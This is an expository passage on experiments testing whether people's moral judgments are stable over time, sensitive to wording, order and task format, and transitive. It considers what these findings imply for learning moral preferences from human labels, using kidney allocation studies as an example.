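Boerstler and colleagues studied decisions closer to those that people might want a machine to learn. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and asked them to complete ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled. The analysis covers the participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

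Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability, or how often each participant gave their most frequent answer to a repeated case. Three of the repeated cases in Study Two had a fairly obvious answer. In one, patient A would gain 20 years to B's 5, had two elderly dependents to B's none, had waited longer and was of normal weight, while B's only advantage was working ten more hours a week. Stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 percent in these three cases, and 85.8, 86.4 and 87.9 percent in the three that divided participants. Only one case in Study One divided people to a similar degree, and its stability was 89.7 percent.

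The 93.1 percent average over all six cases in Study Two depends heavily on the researchers' decision to make half of them easy. Participants also varied widely. In the comparison between a patient who would gain 25 years and one who would gain 20 but had waited longer, 20 participants always chose the same patient, while a few split their choices almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered every repeated case the same way each time.

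Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time, so few can have noticed that they had clicked on the wrong patient. Answers that took at least nine seconds were no more stable than answers overall. In the three divisive cases, participants were slower when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds against 6. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since the patients differed on all five features in both the easy case above and the divisive ones.

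Participants changed their answers more often when a choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and used it to calculate the gap between the two patients' scores. In the divisive cases, people with a larger gap gave more stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This is partly circular, because the answers used to fit the model included those to the repeated cases. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the model will tend to give those patients similar scores.

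Close cases are also the most informative for a learner. Everyone who values years of life at all will choose a patient who would gain 20 years over an otherwise similar one who would gain 5, so that choice barely narrows down anyone's weights. To find out how many years of life a judge considers equal to one dependent, a researcher has to ask about patients the judge finds hard to choose between.

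### Fitting a model to each session

Most of the 60 comparisons in a session were new, so Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the rule behind the answers. They trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two models from the same person predicted the same choice, over all possible comparisons. This agreement is called model stability. For reference, they did the same with invented answers from a policy that checks the features in a fixed order and never makes a mistake. They also compared models of different people. These are the average percentages for one type of model, the random forest:

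| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| Perfectly consistent policy, different sessions | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Different people, all sessions of each | 75.2 | 73.4 |

Even the perfectly consistent policy reached only about 88 percent, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule. The relevant shortfall is therefore the 7 to 9 points between people and the policy, and the figure of 80 percent doesn't mean that people changed a fifth of their views.

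Boerstler and colleagues take that shortfall as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next, but random errors could also produce it. If a judge keeps the same rule but departs from it at random in one answer out of ten, each session's model will learn from a different set of errors, and the models will agree less. A fairer baseline would be a fixed rule with as many random departures as real participants show.

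People agreed with themselves only about 6 points more than with other people, but the true difference is probably larger. The comparison between people used models trained on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the comparison within one person used models trained on one session each. Models trained on more answers are more accurate, which raises the agreement between people relative to the agreement within one person.

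### What a stability score can hide

Response stability can never fall below 50 percent, because one of the two answers must account for at least half of the total. It also overstates how steady people are. Consider a judge who tosses a coin each time and sees a case six times. There are 64 equally likely sequences of answers. In 2 of them all six answers match, in 12 five match, in 30 four match, and in the remaining 20 the answers divide evenly. The expected score is

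(2 × 6 + 12 × 5 + 30 × 4 + 20 × 3) / (64 × 6) = 252 / 384 ≈ 66 percent

With ten showings, it is about 62 percent. The table gives the expected score for judges who choose A with different probabilities:

| Times shown | 50 percent (coin) | 60 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 76 | 84 |
| 6 | 66 | 67 | 81 |
| 10 | 62 | 65 | 80 |
| 20 | 59 | 62 | 80 |

The bias is serious only for judges who waver a lot. When a case is shown six times, someone who answers by tossing a coin has almost the same expected score as someone who chooses A 60% of the time, and more than one in five people tossing a coin will give the same answer at least five times. One person's score on one case is therefore weak evidence of whether they have a view about it.

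A high average can also hide judges who answer at random. If 30 percent of judges had no steady preference and tossed a coin each time, while the rest always gave the same answer, the average stability over six showings would still be about 90 percent.

These scores also need converting before they can be compared with the results for sacrificial dilemmas. A judge whose stability is s will give different answers on two random occasions with a probability of about 2s(1 − s). In the kidney case, the average stability of 85.8 percent and the reported spread imply that about a fifth of all pairs of answers from the same person would differ. The 14 percent instability in that case therefore represents more inconsistency than the 14 percent of participants who crossed the midpoint in the dilemmas. The converted rate of about a fifth is fairly close to the 25 percent who crossed the midpoint or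 moved onto or off "neither".

### Four hundred judges

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, run by a team that included several researchers from the earlier kidney study. The team asked people to complete five sessions, about two days apart on average. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Each session again had 60 comparisons, with eight features for each patient, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six cases appeared twice in every session, so participants who completed at least three sessions saw each of these cases six to ten times.

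The researchers chose the repeated cases to differ in how much the features conflicted. In two cases, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two others, two features favoured each patient. In one of these, patient A had no convictions and didn't drink, while patient B had two convictions and one drink a day, but was less obese and had three children to support. In the last two cases, four features favoured each patient.

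On average, participants departed from their own most frequent answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when almost everything favoured one patient. Because of the bias in the measure, an average stability of 80 percent could in principle come from a group in which more than half of the participants answered at random and the rest never changed their answers.

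Keswani and colleagues also found three factors associated with lower stability. People were less stable in cases where the options were nearly equal according to a model of their other answers. They were also less stable if their fitted model spread its weight over many features. Based on the reported coefficient, predicted stability is about 8 points lower for someone who relies equally on two features than for someone who relies on one, and another 8 points lower for someone who relies equally on four. Slower answers were also associated with lower stability, as in the earlier study.

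Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise, since it varies with how people decide. The link between instability and close cases is convincing. Keswani and colleagues estimated closeness from non-repeated cases only, which avoids the circularity in the earlier kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues. But a judge who answers erratically about everything will have small fitted weights, so their formula will make every case look close for that judge. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. The two analyses agree, so neither flaw is likely to explain the whole result.

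The link with the number of features is more doubtful. If someone answered at random, a model fitted to 60 of their answers would give all eight features small weights by chance, so the person would seem to have considered all of them. Some participants who seem to have complicated views may only have been inconsistent.

The greater variation in answers when options are close or the judge hesitates is also compatible with ordinary noise. In a Bradley–Terry model, the judge's weights stay fixed, yet the answers vary most when the two scores are close. So the results show that some cases are noisier than others, but not whether anyone's view has changed.

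### Four groups of judges

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each session to look for changes of view. They corrected the agreement between sessions for chance. If two models agree on 80 percent of comparisons and chance alone would give 50 percent, their score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Models tended to agree less when their sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. (The paper's prose calls this correlation positive, but the figure and the conclusion are negative.) This is evidence of real change, though weak, because independent errors would lower agreement equally whether the sessions were two days or eight days apart.

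They then divided the participants at the median on each kind of stability:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable responses | 147 | 49 |
| Unstable responses | 55 | 153 |

About half of the participants necessarily count as unstable on each measure, however steady people are in general. The formula for the overall stability of someone's models adds up the scores for successive sessions without dividing by the number of scores, so as written it favours people who completed more sessions.

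The two groups with stable responses came to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Participants with unstable responses but stable models used many features throughout and changed little. The group that was unstable on both measures also used many features, and the importance of each feature shifted from session to session. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between these shifts and the number of sessions. But they measured the total shift since the first session, which can only grow, so a positive correlation was bound to appear. A more informative result is that this group shifted more than the others. Its members also answered faster than the other participants with unstable responses, which may mean they thought less about each case.

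Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on 80 percent of each person's answers and tested how well it predicted the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When the language model GPT-2 was trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was only 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors for every group. Some of the 16-point gap is unavoidable because a judge who wavers more has a lower noise ceiling, so a better network could eliminate only the rest.

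The researchers also trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, networks trained on session one, three or four made more errors as the sessions went on, while those trained on session two showed no clear increase. Steady random noise would raise the error rate from the start but would not make it grow over time, so either these participants' views drifted or they became more careless. The rise in errors was only a few points.

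### Whether a changed answer is noise

Suppose a judge sees the same case eight times and chooses A four times and B four times. Response stability is 50 percent regardless of their order. If the answers are A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B, the judge is probably wavering. If they are A, A, A, A, B, B, B, B, something has changed, since only 2 of the 70 possible orders contain a single switch. But the order doesn't show whether the judge thought of a good argument after the fourth answer or stopped paying attention.

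Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it comes from reflection, new information or growing experience with such cases. They contrast this with changes that come from morally arbitrary causes, such as tiredness or wandering attention. Someone who wants a machine to follow people's moral views should generally let it follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones. (A legitimate change is not always an improvement, since people can reflect carefully and end up with a worse view.)

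The growing reliance on one feature is compatible with three explanations, which differ in how the sessions should be used. Participants may have become tired of comparing eight features and settled for the one they cared about most, in which case the first session is the best guide to their views. Or they may have started without settled priorities and worked them out by making choices, which psychologists call preference construction. The last session would then be the best guide. The differences between sessions may also be only random. Averaging all the sessions would be right in that case, but a mistake in the other two.

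Sessions took about 22 minutes and were roughly two days apart, so tiredness from one session should have worn off by the next. But boredom with the whole study or a habit of using shortcuts could have built up across sessions. Researchers could test these explanations by paying participants for careful answers in the last session, or by giving some of them a long break before it. If people went back to using more features, that would suggest boredom.

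Changes in answers to sacrificial dilemmas are also hard to interpret because they can have different causes. *Beyond Trolleyology* explains the CNI model, which separates three influences on such answers: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. Someone who first says that a bystander should push the man and later says the opposite may now care less about the five lives, care more about the rule against killing, or just be more reluctant to act. Repeating one version of a dilemma can't show which influence changed, so the model uses four versions, in which acting does more good than harm or more harm than good, and a norm either forbids or requires the action.

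People's answers may also vary because they have no settled view. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some of the least consistent participants may not have formed their preferences yet, while others may prefer to think each case through from the beginning. A researcher could wait for the first group to make up their minds. For the second group, it would make more sense to show them their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by.

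Asking people how they decided would help, but their accounts need checking. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings seem to have matched the fitted models least well for people with stable responses, probably because these people named more features than their choices reflected. The difference between the groups was borderline significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared rankings instead. Interviews about kidney decisions can explore people's reasons in more depth.

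Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong think that unexplained changes are also a problem for moral philosophy. If someone says that an act should be done and a week later says that it shouldn't, though the facts are the same, the two judgments can't both be correct. Philosophers who test theories against their judgments about cases would then be relying on poor data. Averaging many judgments reduces this problem because random variations partly cancel out, but it doesn't help with a single decision, such as which patient should get the one available kidney.

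We don't know whether hospital staff would change their answers as often. The participants in all these experiments were lay people judging imaginary cases, with nothing at stake. Doctors might be more consistent because they are trained and have to justify their decisions, or less consistent because they know of more considerations. Many participants dropped out of the kidney studies, and the researchers discarded sessions with failed attention checks, so the remaining answers may be more careful than those in an ordinary online survey.

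All of these experiments lasted days or weeks. Keswani and colleagues expect that preferences might change more over longer periods, when people have children, fall ill or see a relative wait for a transplant. A model might therefore become outdated even for people whose judgments are steady from week to week. A larger share of these long-term changes would probably be legitimate, since people would have had more experiences that could give them reason to reconsider.

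## Experiments that change the wording, order or form of the question

Some judges change their answer when they see an identical question a week later. This occasion noise averages out over many answers. The experiments in this section keep the morally relevant facts the same and change something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the description mentions the people who live or the people who die. If the change affects answers, it tends to push people in the same direction, so the shift doesn't average out. Asking a thousand people the question with the same wording only measures more precisely how people respond to that wording.

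Psychologists call it a framing effect when people choose differently because the same options are worded differently. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants chose between two programs to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under program C, while program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D, yet 72 percent of participants favoured A and only 22 percent favoured C.

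### Trolley cases in two orders

The order of the questions can also change the answers. Professional philosophers might resist this effect, at least for cases they have discussed for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In their Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. In Drop, someone saves them by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two cases, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

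| Case | Mean rating when shown first | Mean rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The middle of the scale is 4, so the average verdict on Switch changed from mildly good to mildly bad when people had just read about a worse-looking killing. Psychologists often express such shifts as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The shift was 0.62 for Switch, 0.31 for Drop and 0.18 for Push.

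Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the order affected philosophers' ratings less than other people's, although their analysis would very probably have detected even a small difference. Their first experiment, published in 2012, had pointed the same way. One pair of cases in it compared snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to give up one's own. The share who rated these as equally good or bad depended on which came first, and it moved by 13 percentage points among philosophers, 19 among other academics and 11 among non-academics, according to a table in Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*

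In the 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. It also made no difference whether philosophers knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the shift was smaller, from 42 to 52 percent. Because there were only 99 specialists, this is weak evidence that they are more susceptible to order effects, but it does not support the idea that they are immune. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later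 studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers.

The evidence that order affects people's principles is weaker. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others, which would explain why Push seems worse than Switch. In the 2012 experiment, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one order of cases and 46 percent after the other. In 2015, the figures were 59 and 62 percent, a small difference in the opposite direction.

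Order affects some cases more than others. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that only judgments of normally acceptable actions shift, and only when the case just before them involves an action that people reject. The large shift for Switch fits this rule, though the smaller shifts for Push and Drop don't quite fit. One plausible explanation is that people who have just condemned Push notice the resemblance and feel they ought to condemn Switch too, while people who have approved of Switch still reject Push. If so, the order effect comes partly from an effort to be consistent.

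### Lives saved and lives lost

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave their participants versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the risky program when the description mentioned deaths, but 32 percent did when it mentioned people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be rational. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. The safe program would then be better in the first description than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if Mandel is right, the same words should have the same effect whenever they appear. But participants who had already seen a similar problem with the opposite wording divided more evenly. This counts against Mandel's explanation but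 doesn't rule it out, since people may have wanted their second answer to match their first.

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, to estimate how large such effects usually are. In the experiments that showed the two wordings to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve and the line between "right" and "wrong" falls halfway between the two averages, about 60 percent of people would call an act right under one wording and 40 percent under the other.

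The true average is probably smaller. Few small studies reported weak effects, and many results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that studies without significant results often went unpublished. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding 93 hypothetical missing results to make the distribution symmetrical. This lowered the average to 0.22, or a split of about 54 to 46 percent in the same example. The correction is uncertain because it assumes that missing studies explain all of the asymmetry.

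The effect was about the same size for students and other people, and online and in the laboratory. It was slightly larger when lives were at stake (0.51, compared with 0.43 when they were not), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The effects varied between experiments much more than sampling error would explain. Given the reported variation, the true effect could plausibly be close to zero for some scenarios and above 1 for others.

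A more serious limitation is that most of the results come from one story. The original disease problem contributed 116 of them, modified versions another 91, and all other scenarios about 36. Demaree-Cotton excludes the disease problem from her survey because choosing a program is not the same as judging what is morally right. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count it as a moral judgment because other people's lives depend on the choice. Counting it seems reasonable, but we may not learn much about lying or theft from a result about risky public health programs.

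People can answer differently when the wording changes without making a mistake. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people read 15 stories and judged the acts using one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words differ in meaning, so someone could consistently think an act wrong but not blameworthy. A researcher who pools labels from surveys with different adjectives would mistake this difference in meaning for disagreement.

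### How many judgments depend on the frame

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, so nobody should trust one without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replies that their reliability depends on how often framing changes people's judgments. She discusses an experiment in which Nick lies about a defect in the car he is selling to Kathy. Among participants who first read a version in which Nick and Kathy were strangers, 88 percent rated the lie as worse when the two were friends. Among those who read the version with friends first, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton concludes that the order changed the judgment of 22 percent of people and made no difference for the other 78 percent.

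Demaree-Cotton made the same calculation for 30 statistically significant effects from several studies and found that, on average, 80 percent of people would have given the same answer under either frame. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unjustified belief has a 45 percent chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton adds that most of the experiments used strange dilemmas, and that research outside ethics finds weaker framing effects where people have strong attitudes. People would presumably judge torturing a child the same way however the question was worded.

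Her average leaves out the comparisons that found no significant effect, so in that respect it is unfavourable to her own argument. But her calculation, which McDonald and colleagues also criticise, relies on the difference between groups, and this gives only the minimum share of people who would answer differently if the wording changed. Suppose 60 percent of one group call an act right when the description mentions saving, and 40 percent of another group do so when it mentions killing. If the wording can only push people in one direction, it changes 20 percent of the answers. But if 40 percent of people would switch from "right" to "wrong" and another 20 percent would switch the other way, the difference would still be 20 points, although 60 percent would answer differently.

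Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that an average of 20 percent could mean that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time. In the second case, a learner could identify those people and treat their labels with more caution, but this wouldn't help if everyone is equally vulnerable. She also considers that several frames might act on one judgment. If three independent influences each decided 20 percent of answers, about 49 percent would depend on at least one of them, though in practice they might cancel out.

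To learn who changes their answer, researchers have to show the same people both versions of a question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. This is a much weaker claim than that moral judgments are unreliable in general. Such experiments also need a comparison group that sees the same wording twice. Otherwise, researchers could mistake changes that would have happened anyway, like those in the repeated sacrificial dilemmas, for effects of the frame.

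Even small effects could matter. Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change how strongly people hold a view without changing the view itself. A rating that falls from 7 to 5 leaves the label the same but affects any model trained on the ratings. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that framing effects would be a problem even if they were as small as the philosopher Joshua May claims. How much error we can accept depends on the decision, so an error rate that is harmless in a quiz about hypothetical trolley cases might be unacceptable in a system that allocates organs.

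### Rating, choosing and matching

Judgments can also change when the description stays the same and only the form of the answer changes. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 719 participants, in which the ranking of two killings depended on how the researchers asked for it. One was killing a person directly, with heinous violence, to save many others, and the other was killing a person through some intervening mechanism to save a few.

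*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for an earlier presentation of the research. In one experiment, 305 people recruited online rated six pairs of acts. Those who saw only one kind of act gave direct killing to save 100 people an average of 0.13, and indirect killing to save five a better score of 1.32. Those who saw both acts on the same page gave direct killing 0.59 and indirect killing 0.50. The gap clearly depended on the format, but the second pair of averages is so close that it is better described as a tie than a firm preference for direct killing.

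Matching tasks had a larger effect. In a matching task, the number of lives saved by one act is missing, and the judge fills in the number that would make the two acts equally right. If a judge writes that direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as indirect killing that saves five, then direct killing to save 100 must be better still. These are the average shares of scenario pairs in which participants favoured direct killing to save 100, or implied that they did:

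| Participants | Choice or rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| 97 people, choice against matching | 60 percent (choice) | 92 percent |
| 93 people, rating against matching | 53 percent (rating) | 93 percent |
| 134 undergraduates, who did both about two weeks apart | 53 percent (choice or rating) | 86 percent |

The undergraduate experiment is the most informative because the same people gave both sets of answers. Some of them would have changed their minds in two weeks anyway, but random changes would be unlikely to move the average from 53 to 86 percent. Choice and rating gave almost the same results, while matching gave different ones. Matching may draw attention to the number of lives because the judge has to answer with a number. It also assumes that some number would make direct killing as acceptable as the other act, so a judge who thinks no number would cannot answer truthfully.

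Landy and colleagues also found that undergraduates with more faith in their intuitions were more prone to these reversals. The correlation was only 0.24, so this trait accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in susceptibility.

The effect also appears in judgments about medical treatments. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked 500 people about pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for the patient's quality of life. People gave more priority to effectiveness in matching tasks than when they chose between treatments or rated them, and more when they saw the treatments together than one after the other. A hospital surveying the public on how it weighs these two goals could therefore get different answers depending on the form of the survey.

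### A view measured badly, or a judgment made by the task

These results may mean that judges have stable views that the tasks measure badly. For example, a judge might have a settled opinion about how many lives could justify a direct killing, but matching distorts the answer by making numbers too prominent. Researchers would then try to find a less distorting task, or estimate the distortion and subtract it. Alternatively, people may construct the judgment when asked, using whatever the task brings to mind, as Landy and colleagues think happens for at least some moral judgments. There would then be no earlier opinion about the number of lives for a better task to reveal.

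The results of *Fallible but improvable* (2026) seem to favour the idea that people have stable moral views. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, and they rated the two cases differently in 62 percent of pairs. They were more consistent when they judged the cases again. The total gap between their ratings across the five pairs fell from 5.1 to 3.7 points for people who saw the cases separately, and from 5.1 to 3.0 for those who saw each pair on one screen. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether those answers were consistent did not clearly improve consistency further. In 30 percent of the inconsistent pairs, the gap did not change.

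These people may have corrected mistakes in reporting what they already thought, worked out a new view when they saw the two cases together, or guessed that the researchers wanted matching answers. Consistency alone can't distinguish these explanations. Someone who first gave the two cases a 2 and a 5 could become consistent by giving both a 2 or both a 5. If people reached the same final answer whichever case they saw first and whichever task they began with, that would be better evidence of a stable view. In the trolley experiment, people were more likely to give Switch the same rating as Push if they had just seen Push, but this made their opinion of Switch depend more on the order of the cases.

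Both readings may be right about different judgments. Judgments about Push hardly changed in the trolley experiment, which suggests that many people had a fairly settled view of it, whereas they may have formed their view of Switch on the spot. Judgments formed on the spot need not be arbitrary. People may build them from lasting concerns about killing and saving lives, and give those concerns different weights in different tasks. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts framing with priming, the supposed influence of incidental details such as holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk. It argues that priming effects are not real, so we shouldn't treat framing as part of a general picture in which small changes in the surroundings easily transform people's judgments.

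### Two predictable tasks with opposite results

A judge who gives lives a different weight in each task would be easy to predict within each task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge scores an act by the number of lives it saves, subtracts 3 points if the killing is direct, and never makes a mistake. Each life adds 0.02 points in a rating task and 0.1 points in a matching task, where the judge has to think about the number of lives.

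| | Rating task | Matching task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct killing that saves 100 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Indirect killing that saves 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Act ranked higher | Indirect killing | Direct killing |
| Lives direct killing must save to equal indirect killing that saves 5 | 155 | 35 |

Twenty comparisons set indirect killing that saves five people against direct killing that saves 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 200. In the rating task, the judge ranks direct killing higher in the five comparisons where it saves at least 160 people. In the matching task, the judge's answers imply the same ranking in the 17 comparisons where it saves at least 40. Neither set of labels is random or trivial. With enough cases, a model could learn either rule and predict every new answer in the same task. The judge would also give the same answers a week later.

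The two tasks agree in only 8 of the 20 comparisons. A model that had learned the rating rule perfectly would correctly predict only 40 percent of answers in the matching task, worse than a coin toss. Its perfect score on held-out ratings would not reveal this, because those ratings came from the same task as the training data.

If a researcher pooled the answers without recording the task, the other 12 comparisons would each have two contradictory labels. No model given only the lives saved and the method of killing could match more than 28 of the 40 labels, or 70 percent. The judge would look noisy, although every answer followed a fixed rule. Adding the task as a feature would restore perfect prediction, but someone would still have to decide which task's answers the model should follow in a real decision. If the two weights were averaged, each life would count for 0.06 points and direct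 killing would have to save 55 people, a figure the judge never gave in either task.

Researchers can check whether a person's moral view depends on the task by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another. Accurate predictions on the second task are better evidence of a stable view than any score within one task. If the predictions fail, it may still be useful to predict answers in the form closest to the decision someone has to make. A doctor with one kidney to allocate has to choose between patients, so choices between pairs are a sensible way to collect labels. But the kidney experiments repeated only choices between pairs, so the stability of those choices can't show whether the same people would rank the patients in the same order if they rated them one at a time.

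## Experiments that test whether one person's judgments cohere

A judge who always chooses the same kidney patient from a given pair, whatever the week or the wording of the question, can still prefer patient A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences are intransitive, and no set of scores can represent them. But a single cycle is weak evidence of intransitive preferences if the answers are noisy. Suppose a judge firmly ranks A above B and B above C, but clicks on the wrong patient in one answer out of ten. If the only mistake is in the choice between A and C, the three answers form a cycle, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1 percent. Mistakes in both of the other choices, but not in this one, produce the opposite cycle, with a probability of 0.9 percent. The judge will therefore seem intransitive 9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for someone who tosses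 a coin for every answer.

Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. Seven options form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, so a judge with a fixed ranking and a 10 percent error rate will produce about three cycles on average in a single round of answers. To find out whether the judge's view is intransitive, researchers have to repeat each comparison and decide how much of the variation to attribute to noise.

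That decision can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined studies designed to make people choose intransitively and showed that the data from many of them are consistent with transitive preferences. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that a brain-imaging study had classified people as intransitive using an index that no model of choice supported. They reclassified the same people using two explicit models.

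Someone can also change their answers unusually often without being intransitive. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to a part of the frontal lobes faced ten choices about art, ten about brands and ten about gambles, and made each choice 15 times. Their answers often changed, but every patient's choices fitted a probabilistic model of transitivity.

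### One ranking with errors, or several rankings

A transitive judge's answers might vary because the judge has one fixed ranking but sometimes departs from it. The weak utility model requires only that the judge choose the higher-ranked option in each pair at least half the time. Tversky tested this condition in 1969, according to *Intransitive and Transitive Preferences*. A high-certainty version allows only infrequent errors, for example in at most 10 percent of answers to any pair.

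Alternatively, the ranking itself might vary. A judge could put waiting time first when thinking about fairness and years of life first when thinking about benefit, while following the current ranking without error. The random utility model describes this kind of variation and assumes that the ranking is transitive at every moment.

The random utility model limits how often the judge can choose each option. Suppose a judge ranks three patients on 100 occasions, with A above B on 80 of them and B above C on 70. A is below B on 20 occasions and B is below C on 30, so on at least 50 occasions A is above B and B is above C. On those occasions A must also be above C. In general,

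P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

which we can rearrange as the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If the judge picks A over C 60 percent of the time, the left-hand side is 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.9, which satisfies the inequality. If the judge picks A over C only 40 percent of the time, the left-hand side is 1.1, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce those answers.

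The models can disagree about the same judge, as these invented percentages show:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 95 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 80 | 70 | 60 | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| 80 | 70 | 40 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 100 | 100 | 60 | Fits | Fails | Fails |

The judge in the fourth row usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These percentages could come from someone who follows the ranking ABC 40 percent of the time, and BCA, CAB and CBA 20 percent of the time each. Voters who each have consistent views can produce a majority cycle in the same way. The judge in the last row could have a single ranking and make mistakes only about A and C. A ranking that changes between occasions can't explain those answers, because someone who always ranks A above B and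 B above C must always rank A above C.

### Twenty-eight people and seven moral principles

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) applied these models to moral choices. They describe their study as the first mathematically correct test of whether moral preferences are transitive. The 28 participants compared violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used repeated answers to estimate how often each person chose each option, and analysed each person's choices separately.

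In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) later gave language models a task based on this design. They took one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing from a database that Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Moral foundations vignettes*. In one comparison, the models judge whether it is worse for a boy to set traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care, or for the US ambassador to joke in Britain about the stupidity of Americans, which violates loyalty.

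All 28 people's answers were consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model. The high-certainty model performed poorly, so people did not follow a single ranking with only occasional slips. Regenwetter and colleagues then used Bayesian model selection, which compares how probable each model made the answers before anyone had seen them. This method favours models that rule out many possible answers but not the ones people gave. The random utility model did best. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is some order in moral opinions that appear chaotic, and that policymakers face extreme differences between people as well as uncertainty within each person.

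Twenty-eight people is a small sample. If 10 percent of the population were intransitive, a sample of this size would still have a 5 percent chance of including no such person. The dissertation *Testing transitivity using inequality-constrained inference* (Huang, 2024) also reports that human moral preferences largely satisfy transitivity, but it is not independent support, because Huang worked on the 2025 study and Regenwetter supervised the dissertation.

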